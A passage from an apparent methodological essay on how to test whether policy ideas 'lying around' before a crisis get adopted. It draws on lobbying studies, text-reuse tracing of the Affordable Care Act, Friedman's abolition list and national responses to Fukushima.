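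Karch and colleagues warn that compacts differ from ordinary policies. Their study is also a limited test of whether preparation works in a crisis, because states join compacts without one. Since every compact has a text, the study can't compare ready proposals with unready ones. Even the list of 43 may omit drafts that no state enacted.

The date at which researchers stop counting adoptions can also change the results. In *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?*, Mallinson and Jansa (2025) repeated a standard analysis of 83 policies, each adopted by at least 42 states, adding one year of adoptions at a time. The estimated influence of neighbouring states varied widely until about 20 states had adopted a policy. For laws protecting victims of sex crimes during criminal proceedings, the estimate was not statistically significant with 30 adopters, then became significant, stopped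 being significant at 40, and was significant again at 48.

Mallinson and Jansa point out that studying only policies that have finished spreading could make the pro-innovation bias worse. A proposal register scored at several dates avoids both this problem and the problem of studying policies too early, because it includes the failures from the start.

### Issues taken from lobbyists' desks

There is a list of interstate compacts, but nobody keeps one of everything people want from the US federal government. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) nonetheless found a way to sample these demands. They objected that much writing about lobbying relied on captivating examples, and that political scientists often studied only issues that were well publicised or had reached the last stages of the policy process.

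The researchers drew at random from the reports that lobbying organisations must file by law, so busier organisations, which file more reports, were more likely to be selected. At each organisation they asked an in-house lobbyist which federal issue he or she had dealt with most recently. Between 1999 and 2002 this produced 98 issues, ranging from trade with China to the pay of clinical social workers in nursing facilities. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and then followed each issue for about four years.

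After two years, policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues, had changed modestly on 13 and had changed significantly on 17. After four years, it had still not changed on 58, while it had changed modestly on 13 and significantly on 27. Congress never held a floor vote on 47 of the issues, so a researcher who started from floor votes would have missed nearly half of the issues lobbyists were working on.

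Success stories leave out proposals that were ready, popular and well funded but still failed, such as the proposal to abolish a 3 per cent federal tax on phone bills. Congress had created the tax in 1898, when telephones were a luxury, to help pay for the Spanish-American War. Nearly 100 groups wanted to end it, including large companies and consumer organisations, and nobody organised against them. The bill passed the House in May 2000 with two votes against, but Senate leaders had other priorities and put it off. Supporters then tried to attach it to a spending bill, which the president vetoed for other reasons. By the next Congress the budget surplus had gone, and the bill died in committee.

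Policy changed on 41 per cent of the issues, but this figure is not *p*₁. Lobbyists rarely spend time on hopeless causes, so the sample leaves out many of the weakest ideas. One issue can also include several proposals. Members of Congress introduced an average of nine bills per issue, almost 900 in all. If each of the 40 changes had enacted one of these bills, the success rate per bill would have been about 4.5 per cent, which happens to match the invented example. This estimate is rough because many bills repeat or compete with each other and some of the changes came from government agencies.

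Including the failures made it possible to see what separated them from the successes. People seeking change had an estimated 24 per cent chance of getting it within two years when the president's administration was not defending existing policy, but only 6 per cent when it was. That difference has nothing to do with how well anyone had drafted a proposal.

The attacks of September 11, 2001 came in the middle of the study. Baumgartner and colleagues describe a "mad rush" in Washington to present every issue as one of national security. The road sign makers' trade association asked for more federal money, arguing that Americans would need better signs to avoid traffic jams after an attack. Some lobbies got proposals they had already been working on into the new security laws. Someone reading those laws could see which proposals were included, but not how many lobbies had tried to add one.

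The rush had little visible effect on the sampled issues. A new way of presenting the issue had taken hold by the next Congress on only four of the 98. The new arguments were about local control of forest roads, protesters at abortion clinics, fairness between online and ordinary shops, and the government's need for the revenue from the phone tax, and none concerned security. The effect of the attacks was also hard to separate from that of the 2000 presidential election, which changed the course of 17 of the 87 issues still open at the time.

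This is weak evidence against the lying-around thesis. The team found 40 of the issues in 2001 and 2002, so on some of them lobbyists may already have been talking about security at the first interview. Only seven issues concerned defence and national security, and none was mainly about civil liberties, a subject the researchers say the attacks transformed. Most of the other proposals did not address terrorism, so they don't count as passed over in that crisis. The study is a good measure of how often lobbying leads to change in general. To measure how often it does so in a crisis, a researcher would have to sample the same way from the subjects the crisis affected, using reports filed before it began.

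In *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues return to the same list of 98 issues to ask whether the original winners are still the winners. A collection of success stories could not support this follow-up because it would include no losers.

### When adopted ideas are enough

Adopted ideas can test one version of the thesis, the claim that a ready proposal is *necessary* for major change. A single major change that officials improvised from nothing would refute it, and researchers can only find such a case among the changes that governments made. In the invented example, the tenth idea refutes the claim if someone confirms that nobody had worked it out beforehand.

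The researcher must choose the adopted ideas without knowing which were ready. *The Pre-Positioning Problem* fails this condition if it chose its three American laws because they had earlier proposals, since laws chosen that way could not have produced a counterexample. The sample must also be fairly large. If governments improvise one major change in ten, the chance that ten changes picked at random all had ready texts is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. Finding ready texts for all ten would therefore be unsurprising even though the claim was false.

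Political scientists have disagreed about whether cases without the outcome also count. The usual advice was to test a necessary condition only on cases where the outcome occurred. In a 2002 article, Jason Seawright argued that the other cases also carry information. A government that passed over an unready idea might have adopted it, which would have refuted the claim. Kevin Clarke, Bear Braumoeller and Gary Goertz published replies. Clarke's drew on an old puzzle in philosophy. "All ravens are black" means the same as "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", so a white shoe seems to support the statement about ravens, though hardly anyone would examine shoes to test it.

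In the invented example, how strongly a passed-over idea supports the claim of necessity depends on how many unready ideas there are. Compare that claim with a rival claim that one adopted idea in ten was unready. Suppose a researcher picks an adopted idea and finds that it was ready. This was certain if the claim of necessity is true and had a probability of 0.9 if the rival is true, so the finding multiplies the odds in favour of necessity by 1/0.9, or about 1.11. If the researcher instead picks one of the 1,000 unready ideas and finds that the government passed it over, the probability under the rival claim was 0.999, and the odds rise by a factor of only 1.001. It would take about 105 such ideas to match one adopted idea. With just 20 unready ideas, the probability under the rival claim is 0.95, and it would take about two. Seawright was right that these cases count, but where governments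 adopt very few ideas, each case adds very little support.

A claim that a condition is necessary can pass every test and still be useless. Gravity is necessary for war, since no war has ever happened without it, but it is also present in peacetime. Braumoeller and Goertz call such conditions trivial, and readiness could easily become one. If "lying around" is read so loosely that any old speech counts, every adopted idea was ready, but so was nearly every idea that failed. Advocates had already been working for at least two years on about two-thirds of the issues that Baumgartner and colleagues sampled, most of which led to no change.

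A researcher can check whether the necessity claim is trivial by working out how common readiness is among the ideas that governments passed over. In the column with 1,000 unready ideas, 191 of the 1,190 passed-over ideas were ready, or 16 per cent. That is far below the 90 per cent among adopted ideas, so readiness does distinguish the two groups. In the column with 20 unready ideas, 191 of the 210 passed-over ideas were ready, or 91 per cent. Readiness was common among the adopted ideas there only because it was common among all the ideas. A researcher can therefore refute the necessity claim using adopted ideas alone, but needs the passed-over ideas to tell whether it is trivial.

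### What participants remember

Even with a complete list of proposals, hindsight would affect what witnesses say about each one. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published experiments on how people judge the past once they know how it turned out. Participants read about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Those who weren't told the result gave a British victory about one chance in three, while those told that the British had won put it at more than half. Groups told that a different outcome had occurred also rated that outcome more likely. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people who had been told the outcome to answer as if they did not know it, and they still rated it too likely.

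This tendency, now called hindsight bias, also affects how people remember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to remember giving higher chances than they actually had to events they believed had happened.

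Officials and advocates who lived through a crisis also know how it ended. Someone who knows that Congress enacted a draft may remember it as more complete and more likely to pass than it was, and the rival drafts as never serious. These memories make preparation look like a reliable route to success, even when the witness is honest and was present. Interviewing more witnesses won't help if they all know the outcome. Drafts, letters and interviews that date from before the decision are safer evidence.

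Baumgartner and colleagues conducted interviews of this kind. Before the 2000 election, a business lobbyist told them that a Bush administration would be less likely to go through with new rules on workplace injuries, and in 2001 Congress and President Bush repealed the rules. In 2001, a Cuban-American lobbyist who supported sanctions on Cuba said Fidel Castro was on his "last legs" and predicted dramatic change within six months to a year. In late 2007, Castro was ill but alive, his brother was in charge, and the sanctions were still largely in place.

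## Listing the proposals and measuring how ready they were

Documents written before a crisis are more reliable evidence than witnesses' memories, but the researcher still has to choose which documents to collect. The researcher has to write down the rules for the list of proposals before compiling it, and finish the list before looking up any outcomes.

### Sources and what they leave out

Bills are the easiest source, because legislatures number, date and publish them, including the ones that fail. Members of the US Congress introduce about 10,000 bills in a typical two-year session and about 300 become law, according to LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*. But a list made only of bills leaves out drafts that no member would sponsor and ideas that officials dropped while writing a bill. The Center for Public Integrity reports that more than half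 of the US states keep their drafting files confidential. In Illinois the secrecy covers the alternatives that drafters considered and rejected, which a researcher looking for passed-over proposals would want to see.

Interest groups and legal bodies publish model laws for legislators to copy. In 2019, journalists found 10,000 state bills copied from model legislation over eight years, of which 2,100 became law (Route Fifty, 2022). That 21 per cent is the success rate of copied bills rather than of model laws, because one model can turn up in dozens of bills and a model that no legislator copied is never counted. A researcher can include the uncopied models by starting from the publisher's own catalogue. The Uniform Law Commission, for example, drafts laws for all fifty states. Stramp (2014), in *Understanding State Lawmaking*, followed one of its texts, on moving a guardianship from one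 state to another. Nine states enacted it during the period he studied, and others introduced it but did not pass it.

Think-tank programmes and expert testimony cover ideas that have not reached legislators. Lerner (2017), in *Using Ideas As My Maps*, compared testimony at congressional hearings with the wording of financial laws, including the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, to see which witnesses Congress had listened to. But hearings include only the people the committee invited. Commission reports tend to be detailed and carefully dated, but a commission exists because someone in power already wanted the subject examined, so its proposals start with an advantage. Published treaty drafts are mostly those that governments or campaigners chose to release.

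Private drafts are the hardest to handle. The three-page Treasury plan behind the 2008 bank rescue would not have appeared in any of these published sources, and people know about it because the government used it. Adding such drafts as they become known would bring survivorship bias back into the list. A researcher should include private drafts only from archives that have opened the whole file, including the unused proposals.

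### The cut-off date and the relevance rule

The cut-off is the day before the crisis begins or, for a slow deterioration, the last day before the chosen figure crosses its threshold. If the author later revised a proposal, only the version that existed on that day counts. Proposals written in the first weeks of an emergency are excluded, however good they are, because they were not "lying around" when it started.

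The relevance rule determines which proposals addressed the crisis. One workable rule is to include a proposal if its main provisions would have made the event less likely or reduced the harm. To apply this rule, the people sorting the proposals need to know what happened in the crisis, but they do not need to be told how the government responded.

Software can do a first sort. *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions* (2025) describes a program that searches summaries of congressional bills by meaning. It turns each text into a list of numbers, a vector, and compares two texts by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

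cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) ÷ (|*u*| × |*v*|)

Texts on the same subject score close to 1. For immigration reform, with a minimum score of 0.4, the search returned 100 bills, one of them enacted, and the program calculated an enactment rate of 1 per cent. That rate depends on the minimum: if a higher one had returned 20 bills, including the enacted one, the rate would have been 5 per cent. The researcher therefore has to choose the minimum in advance, and it would help to report the rates at a higher and a lower one too. The total of exactly 100 also looks like a cap on the number of results.

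Several bills may contain the same proposal. Unless the researcher merges them, a popular idea that fails will count as a dozen failures.

### Why it is not enough that an idea existed

Kingdon considered explaining policy by tracing ideas to their origins but gave up on that approach. According to SuperSummary's study guide to his book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, he found that ideas come from many places and that searching for a first source leads to infinite regress, because each source has an earlier one.

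The individual mandate in the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law that Democrats passed in 2010, is a good example. The mandate required people to buy insurance. Massachusetts had adopted one in 2006 under Mitt Romney, a Republican governor. Romney said he got the idea from the Republican politician Newt Gingrich, who got it from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Republicans in Congress had also put a mandate into bills in 1993. A historian could trace the idea further back, to what the people at Heritage had been reading.

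Kingdon compared the world of policy specialists to a "primeval soup". In passages reproduced in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making*, he writes that the soup changes less through wholly new ideas than through the "recombination of previously existing elements". If he is right, every law draws on earlier ideas, even one that officials improvised, so showing that a proposal's ideas existed before the crisis is not enough to show that the proposal was ready.

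Researchers can avoid having to trace a proposal's origins by asking how far it had developed by the cut-off date, which they can judge from the documents that existed then. Kingdon describes specialists as having everything from "vague notions of future directions" to drafted bills, which suggests what to look for.

### A readiness scale

| Grade | State of the proposal on the cut-off date |
|---|---|
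| 1. Mention | Someone has suggested the idea in print |
| 2. Outline | Someone has set out who would do what, and by what kind of law or agreement |
| 3. Specification | The main provisions are fixed, including agencies, amounts, thresholds and dates |
| 4. Enactable text | Complete legal language exists and needs little further drafting |
| 5. Enactable text with a sponsor | A person entitled to introduce or sign the text has taken it up |

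A proposal counts as ready if it is graded 4 or 5. Two people should grade each proposal separately, without knowing whether it was adopted, and report how often they agreed.

Grades 1 to 4 on this scale describe the proposal's text, but grade 5 also requires a backer. For a test, it is better to record backing on a separate scale, for instance 0 for no support beyond the author, 1 for an organisation that campaigns for the proposal, 2 for a legislator or minister, and 3 for someone who controls the agenda, such as a committee chair or head of government.

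The history of American car safety law shows why. According to LegBranch, Senator Abraham Ribicoff introduced a bill to give the federal government much stronger powers over vehicle safety. It had twelve co-sponsors but stalled in committee. Early the next year the committee's chairman, Warren Magnuson, introduced his own bill, which used much of Ribicoff's language, and steered it into law in 1966. Both bills would get grade 5. On the separate scales, their texts score the same, but Ribicoff's bill scores 2 for backing and Magnuson's scores 3. Backing may not fully explain the different outcomes, because Ralph Nader's book attacking the car industry came out between the two bills.

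An invented example shows how much the two can confuse a count. Suppose powerful backers get 10 per cent of their proposals adopted and everyone else gets 1 per cent, however good the text is. Suppose also that 80 of 100 enactable texts have powerful backers, but only 20 of 100 outlines do. The adoption rates are then

enactable texts: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1% = 8.2%

outlines: 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%

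In this example, enactable texts seem to do about three times as well, although drafting has no effect. Comparing texts with similar backing removes this false effect, but it can also remove a real one, because a good draft may itself win over a committee chairman. The researcher should therefore record when each backer joined, since support that came before the full text cannot be a result of it.

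Grading the text alone is feasible on a large scale. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) sets out 31 variables for judging model AI policies and applies them to 91 texts. As a check on the variables, software split the policies into 1,854 overlapping passages of about 200 words and measured how closely each passage matched each variable's definition. According to the paper, these scores show whether a topic is present but do not measure legal force. A clause that creates a fine and a clause that forbids one could get similar scores, so a person still has to read the text.

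### Tracing text into the Affordable Care Act

After listing the proposals, researchers have to find out which ones a government adopted, and a bill's official record can mislead them. The bill that became the Affordable Care Act, HR 3590, was originally a six-page measure on mortgage help for military personnel. The Senate replaced its text with the health reform, and the final law ran to 906 pages. Most of the health bills that members of Congress had debated that year officially failed, but Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014), in *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, developed a way to find their contents in the law.

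They split 28,891 versions of the 11,081 bills in the 2009–10 Congress into sections, because under US drafting rules each section should, as far as possible, contain a single proposition. This gave 119,704 different sections and about 7.2 billion possible pairs.

Comparing every pair of sections closely would have taken too long, so they first looked for shared ten-word sequences. They ignored sequences that occurred more than 100 times and kept pairs with at least five of the others in common, which left about 1.6 million pairs.

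They then aligned each pair with the Smith-Waterman algorithm, which biologists developed to compare genetic sequences. It lines up two texts character by character and looks for the stretch with the highest score. A matching character earns 2 points and a mismatch loses 1. Where one text has extra words, opening the gap costs 5 points and each character in it costs another 0.5. A passage with 600 matching characters, 20 mismatches and three gaps totalling 60 characters would score

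(600 × 2) − (20 × 1) − (3 × 5) − (60 × 0.5) = 1,135

The running score never falls below zero, so unrelated text before a shared passage does not lower that passage's score. This matters because legislators often keep one part of a section and change the rest. For example, the law's requirement that employers give nursing mothers break time and a private place shares a passage with a Senate bill that never left committee, but that passage covers only 59 per cent of one section and 55 per cent of the other.

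To learn what score indicates a shared policy idea, two of the researchers and an assistant read 3,400 of the alignments. They defined a policy idea narrowly, as wording that gives someone a legal power or duty, and agreed with each other more than 90 per cent of the time. Only about 16 per cent of the alignments contained a shared idea. A threshold of 1,046 points best separated these from the rest. A perfect match reaches that score at 523 characters, or about 90 words.

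Many bills use nearly the same boilerplate to set up a commission or require a report, without having any policy in common. The researchers trained a program to recognise boilerplate, and also dropped any match without "shall", "may", "must" or "is amended". In a test on matches that readers had already judged, the method found 97.3 per cent of the shared ideas, but only 65 per cent of the passages it picked out contained one. Most of the errors were boilerplate, so the researchers labelled another 2,000 examples and improved the filter before producing their results.

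Of the law's 432 substantive sections, 312 matched sections of 204 earlier bills (the article's closing discussion gives 232). Only four of the 204 became law on their own. Republicans had sponsored about a quarter of the matching bills, although none of them voted for the law. The nursing home provisions originated with Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican who had worked on the subject for a decade.

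Scoring a proposal register by whole bills would have marked 200 of those bills as failures. The result also shows that officials already had text for 72 per cent of the law, but that share is a poor guide to a draft's chances of being adopted. The same study's figures for the whole Congress are more useful for judging those chances. Of the 11,081 bills, 779, or 7 per cent, shared at least one idea with a law passed later in that Congress. This figure is rough because a single shared section is enough for a bill to count, and because the researchers left out subjects such as trade and public land, where hundreds of bills are nearly identical.

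### What a match proves

A match proves that the wording existed on an earlier date, which is very useful for testing readiness, but not that anyone copied it. Both texts may come from a third, or the bill that eventually passed may have influenced the others before its passage. Wilkerson and his co-authors write that text reuse cannot establish causality. They thought it unusually safe to infer copying for the Affordable Care Act, because its bill, HR 3590, had no earlier health content that other legislators could have borrowed.

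The Dodd-Frank Act came second in their count, with 266 shared ideas, and unlike the health law it was a direct response to a crisis. But they compared it only with bills from the Congress that opened in January 2009, months after the banks had begun to fail, so the matches don't show what was available before the crisis. To find that out, a researcher would have to run the same comparison on earlier Congresses, and on reports and model laws.

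Matching also misses every idea that drafters reworded and any whose source is outside the collection. The collection began in 2009, so the individual mandate could be traced to 1993 only by reading.

*More Effective Than We Thought* (Casas, Denny and Wilkerson, 2020) later dealt with some of these problems by searching for "hitchhikers", whole bills that became law inside other bills. LegBranch reports that hitchhikers made up about half of all the bills that became law over two decades. If about 300 bills in 10,000 pass by themselves, the true success rate is therefore nearer 6 per cent than 3. Counting bills revived from an earlier Congress or adopted only in part, which the study left out, would raise it further.

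*Text as Policy* (2020) tested the method, which treats shared text as a sign of shared policy, on 500,000 state bills. Bills that the National Conference of State Legislatures had classed as covering the same policy shared a lot of text, as did bills from legislators with similar politics and bills from states known to borrow policies from each other.

*More of the same?* (2026), a study of originality in scientific papers, uses a rule that looks promising for finding reworded ideas. It counts two passages as a match if their vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.84 and they share at least six distinctive terms but no run of five words. Wilkerson's team could not find such matches because their first filter discarded any pair without ten-word sequences in common. Applied to laws, the rule would produce more false matches, because two clauses on the same subject can have similar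 wording but opposite effects. A sensible order is to search for copied text first, then reworded text, and then have people who don't know the proposals' origins read the matches.

### An audit of Friedman's own list

In chapter 2 of *Capitalism and Freedom*, Friedman listed fourteen government activities that he called unjustified. The list was published before the outcomes were known, and Econlib (2018) reprints it in full. In the table, "ended" means that governments stopped the activity altogether, and "partly ended" means that they stopped something Friedman gave as an example of it.

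| Activity | Ended? | Crisis beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Parity price supports for farmers | No. Other formulas replaced parity for most crops | |
| 2. Tariffs and trade quotas | Partly. Oil import quotas ended in 1973 | Fuel shortages, but not yet the oil embargo |
| 3. Control of output | Partly. Texas stopped holding back oil production in 1972 | No |
| 4. Rent, price and wage controls | No | Inflation led President Nixon to impose new controls from 1971 to 1974 |
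| 5. Minimum wages and maximum prices | Partly. Interest ceilings ended by 1986 on savings and in 2011 on checking accounts | High inflation, then the 2008 financial crisis |
| 6. Detailed regulation of industries | Partly. Congress freed most rail and road haulage in 1980 and abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995 | Railway bankruptcies, a decade before the first step |
| 7. Federal control of broadcasting | No. One rule on balanced coverage went in 1987 | |
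| 8. Social Security | No | A funding crisis led Congress to raise taxes and the retirement age in 1983 |
| 9. Occupational licensing | No. It has grown | |
| 10. Public housing and mortgage guarantees | No | Federal mortgage guarantees expanded after the 2008 crash |
| 11. The peacetime draft | Yes, in 1973 | The Vietnam War |
| 12. National parks | No | |
| 13. The ban on private mail delivery | No. Urgent letters became an exception in 1979 | A postal strike in 1970 led to a new agency, with the monopoly intact |
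| 14. Publicly owned toll roads | No | |

After more than sixty years, one activity has ended, four have partly ended and nine continue. In the discussion on Econlib, the economist David Henderson counted progress on six items on the list, these five and broadcasting. Another reader saw success only on the draft and the mail. They disagreed because neither had a fixed rule for what counts as success.

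A crisis clearly preceded the change in two of the five activities that ended or partly ended, the draft and the interest ceilings. Texas acted without a crisis. Whether a crisis preceded the other two changes depends on whether fuel shortages count as one and how long a railway bankruptcy stays relevant. Crises also affected four of the activities that continue, and each time the government kept or enlarged the activity. This part of the audit is less reliable than the rest because the crises in the right-hand column were not selected by a rule set in advance.

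The list is a weak test of preparation because most items were at grade 1 or 2 in 1962. In *Milton Friedman's Weird Abolition List*, Bryan Caplan argues that the list was never a plan, and that only Social Security and the draft were economically large at the time. Licensing then covered 5 to 10 per cent of workers, about a quarter of today's share. Friedman went further on medicine, describing what unlicensed practice might look like. Some of the group practices he imagined now exist, but Essential Scholars (2022) notes that everyone who works in them still needs a licence.

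Of the proposals, ending the draft advanced furthest, in both written detail and political backing. Nixon appointed a commission of fifteen people, according to a chapter on Friedman by Essential Scholars. Five of them, including Friedman, opposed the draft, five supported it and five were undecided, but they unanimously recommended abolishing it. Their detailed report existed by the time Congress let the draft lapse. But Nixon had already promised to end the draft in his 1968 campaign, before the report was written, so the proposal's success can't be credited to the report alone.

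Friedman also favoured 100 per cent reserve banking, a much more detailed proposal that is not on the list. Banks normally lend out most of what customers deposit, which is why a run can ruin them. Under this plan, banks would hold cash or central bank money against every dollar in checking accounts, and separate companies would make loans with money that investors had agreed to risk. A group of Chicago economists sent the plan to Washington in March 1933, during the banking crisis. The group included Frank Knight and Henry Simons, two of the teachers Friedman credits in his preface for his philosophy. Congress chose federal deposit insurance that June. Senator Bronson Cutting introduced a bill for the Chicago plan in 1934, but he died in a plane crash in 1935, a few months before Congress passed its next major banking law.

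Under a strict cut-off, the plan does not count as passed over in 1933, because it began circulating after the banks had closed. By 2008 it was clearly old enough to count, since Friedman had set it out again in 1960 and economists had discussed it for 75 years. Congress still left it out of the Dodd-Frank Act, and a bill that Representative Dennis Kucinich introduced in 2011 to end lending against deposits died in committee. But the plan would probably get only grade 3 for 2008, because the legal text from 1934 was written for a banking system that no longer existed. This failure would therefore be included only if the researcher counted detailed plans as well as enactable texts.

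## Choosing crises to compare, including those that changed nothing

A list of proposals includes the ideas that failed, but only for the crises that someone chose to study. People tend to choose crises they remember, and they remember the bank failures of 2008 and the attacks of September 11 partly because famous laws followed. A researcher who compiled a perfect list for only those two crises would still overestimate how often crises lead to change.

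### Selecting on the outcome

Political scientists say that researchers are "selecting on the outcome" when they choose cases because they contain the result to be explained. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, retested well-known arguments with the omitted cases included and showed how much such selection can distort conclusions.

One of the arguments was about why a few poor countries had grown so fast. Scholars had studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, noticed that all five governments tightly controlled workers, and concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow. They had plausible reasons, for instance that quiet unions attract foreign investors.

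Geddes graded labour repression in developing countries from 1, where unions organise freely and strikes are legal and fairly common, to 4, where the government bans or completely controls unions, or strikes never happen. She compared the grades with growth in income per head from 1960 to 1982. Within East Asia, countries that repressed labour more grew faster, and repression accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in growth. Across the wider set of developing countries, it accounted for only 7 per cent, and countries that repressed labour more grew slightly slower. Governments in slow-growing countries repressed labour just as often as those in fast-growing ones.

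A specialist on East Asia would have picked those countries for their location, but this was much the same as picking them for fast growth, because income per head grew by an average of 5.2 per cent a year in East Asia, against 2.2 per cent in Latin America and 1.0 per cent in Africa. Someone who takes every crisis from banking risks the same mistake, because banking has permanent regulators and frequent legislation, and a crisis there may be more likely to change the law than one in a field with neither.

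Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, argue that this bias should worry even researchers who don't want to generalise. A researcher explaining only the 2008 bank rescue still has to judge how much the Treasury's three-page draft contributed, which is hard without knowing how often such drafts have no effect.

### A few failures do not settle it either

Geddes also tested a claim by the sociologist Theda Skocpol, who had traced the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions partly to foreign military pressure. Geddes looked at nine Latin American countries with the kind of landowners and villages that Skocpol's theory required. She counted a country as threatened if it had lost a war and also suffered invasion or lost territory, and she allowed twenty years for a revolution to follow. Of the eight such defeats, only Bolivia's in 1935 was followed by a revolution, in 1952. Mexico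 in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979 had revolutions without a recent defeat. Geddes concluded that the cases cast doubt on Skocpol's argument.

Sekhon pointed out in *Quality Meets Quantity* that her table can also support the opposite conclusion. The seven defeats show that military threat does not guarantee revolution, but it might still make revolution more likely. Testing this requires comparing the rates of revolution with and without a defeat. Revolution followed one defeat in eight. For the rate without a defeat, Sekhon took the four countries with neither a defeat nor a revolution and divided their 684 years of independence into twenty-year periods, which gave about 34. Adding the two revolutions that followed no defeat gives 2 in 36, or about one in eighteen. Counting the quiet years of all nine countries lowers this rate to about one in 34. On either count, revolution was more common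 after a defeat.

The difference may be due to chance. If the true rate of revolution were one in eighteen whether or not a country had lost a war, the probability that at least one of eight defeats would be followed by a revolution would be about 37 per cent. If the rate were one in 34, the probability would be about 21 per cent. Sekhon also warned that weak states may be both more likely to be attacked and more likely to collapse, in which case defeat would not be the cause.

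The same reasoning applies to the lying-around thesis. Unless unready ideas had done at least as well, seven failures among ready proposals would not count against the claim that readiness raises the odds of adoption.

### Which non-events count

Researchers who add failures must decide which ones to include, because most possible outcomes do not occur in most cases. Mahoney and Goertz (2004), in *The Possibility Principle*, proposed that researchers count as negative cases only those in which the outcome was possible. This rule would exclude Norway from a study of whether countries closed their nuclear power stations after the Fukushima accident, because Norway had none.

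Henderson's *Theorizing Negative Cases of Policy Transfer and Diffusion through Policy Learning* gives the two rules for applying the principle. Under the rule of inclusion, a case is relevant if at least one of the supposed causes was present. Under the rule of exclusion, which takes priority, a case is irrelevant if it has any feature that predicts the outcome will not occur. For the lying-around thesis, a case would qualify if there was a crisis or a ready proposal, unless something ruled out adoption. The rule of exclusion removes Norway, no matter how much its newspapers wrote about Fukushima.

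Defenders of the thesis could abuse the rule of exclusion. After a proposal fails, they could say it never had a chance, which protects the thesis from a counterexample just as saying the crisis was not severe enough does. The researcher should therefore list the excluding features beforehand and limit them to those that make adoption physically or legally impossible, or nearly so. Henderson's version is looser because it also excludes cases in which some factor would "significantly complicate" adoption. A hostile finance minister or a proposal's high cost complicates adoption, and excluding all such cases would remove many of the failures that an advocate needs to know about.

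Henderson also counts a rejected policy as a negative case only if there is substantial evidence that officials considered it. That suits the study of how governments learn from each other, but it is too strict here. Drafts that officials never opened are the clearest examples of proposals that were passed over. This rule would exclude such drafts and so bring survivorship bias back at an earlier stage.

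Even with that restriction, negative cases can change a conclusion. Henderson cites a study by Olga Löblová of agencies that judge whether medical treatments are worth paying for. Looking only at countries that set up such an agency made networks of experts seem more influential than they were. In Czechia the experts were active too, but politics obstructed them.

### Four cells

The two supposed causes, a crisis and a ready idea, can each be present or absent, which gives four groups of cases. Each case is one idea in one country over a fixed period, say three years. The researcher records whether the period began with a listed crisis, whether the idea was ready at the cut-off date, and whether the government adopted it.

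| | Ready proposal | No ready proposal |
|---|---|---|
| **Crisis** | How often governments adopt prepared texts in a crisis (*p*₁) | How often they adopt ideas that nobody had worked out (*p*₀) |
| **No crisis** | How often prepared texts succeed in quiet times | How often such ideas succeed in quiet times |

Cases with a crisis and a ready proposal test whether preparing a proposal is likely to lead to its adoption. Cases with a crisis but no ready proposal test whether officials can manage without one. If ready proposals are adopted when there is no crisis, that counts against the claim that only a crisis produces change. Those adoptions also show how often an advocate's draft would have succeeded without a crisis.

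Researchers disagree about whether to include cases with neither a crisis nor an adopted idea. Mahoney and Goertz (2006) report in *A Tale of Two Cultures* that scholars who study a few cases closely leave out those that lack both the cause and the outcome, while statisticians analyse every case. Nobody could list every unadopted idea from periods without a crisis, but a random sample from the same countries and policy fields would be enough.

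Suppose that governments adopt 12 per cent of ready proposals and 4 per cent of unready ones in a crisis, and 5 per cent and 1 per cent in quiet times. Readiness then adds eight percentage points in a crisis and four in quiet times, so a crisis makes preparation worth twice as much:

(12 − 4) − (5 − 1) = 4 extra points

Comparing ratios leads to the opposite conclusion, because readiness triples the chance of adoption in a crisis but multiplies it by five in quiet times. For an advocate deciding how many drafts to write, the differences are the better guide.

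Success stories are all adoptions from the cell with a crisis and a ready proposal. They provide no cases for the other three cells. The most damaging gap is in the cell with a crisis but no ready proposal, because *p*₀ comes from that cell.

Filling all four cells takes many cases, and large statistical studies come closest to doing it. A researcher with only a few cases can still learn something by holding either the shock or the government fixed.

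### One shock, six countries

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan. Every government with reactors heard the news at the same time, and all of them could take up the old idea of closing their reactors for good. Only some of these countries had already put that idea into law.

Germany already had a nuclear phase-out law before the Fukushima accident in 2011. Passed in 2002 under a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens, it banned new reactors and limited how much more electricity existing ones could produce. In late 2010 Angela Merkel's government raised the limits, extending the reactors' lives by an average of twelve years. Days after the accident, it suspended that extension and took the oldest reactors offline. On 30 June the Bundestag voted by 513 to 79 to close eight reactors at once and the other nine in stages by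 2022. The new law cancelled the extra allowances of 2010 and added closing dates, so it drew heavily on the text of the 2002 law.

The case is less clear across all six countries than in Germany, which on its own would be a perfect example of a government adopting an already prepared text.

| Country | Phase-out text before the accident | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Law of 2002, weakened in 2010 | Parliament set closing dates within four months |
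| Belgium | Law of 2003, still in force | Governments extended one reactor's life in 2012 and two more in 2015. Parliament repealed the phase-out in 2025 |
| Switzerland | A popular initiative that voters rejected in 2003 | The government decided in May 2011 not to replace its reactors. A ban on new ones took effect in 2018 |
| Japan | No law | The government set a goal of no nuclear power in the 2030s in 2012, and its successor dropped it |
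| France | No law | A 2015 law set a target of cutting nuclear power to half of electricity by 2025. Parliament delayed the target in 2019 and dropped it in 2023 |
| Britain | No law | The government went on planning new reactors |

Belgium is the most awkward case for the thesis. Its phase-out law was already in force and needed no further action, but successive governments weakened it.

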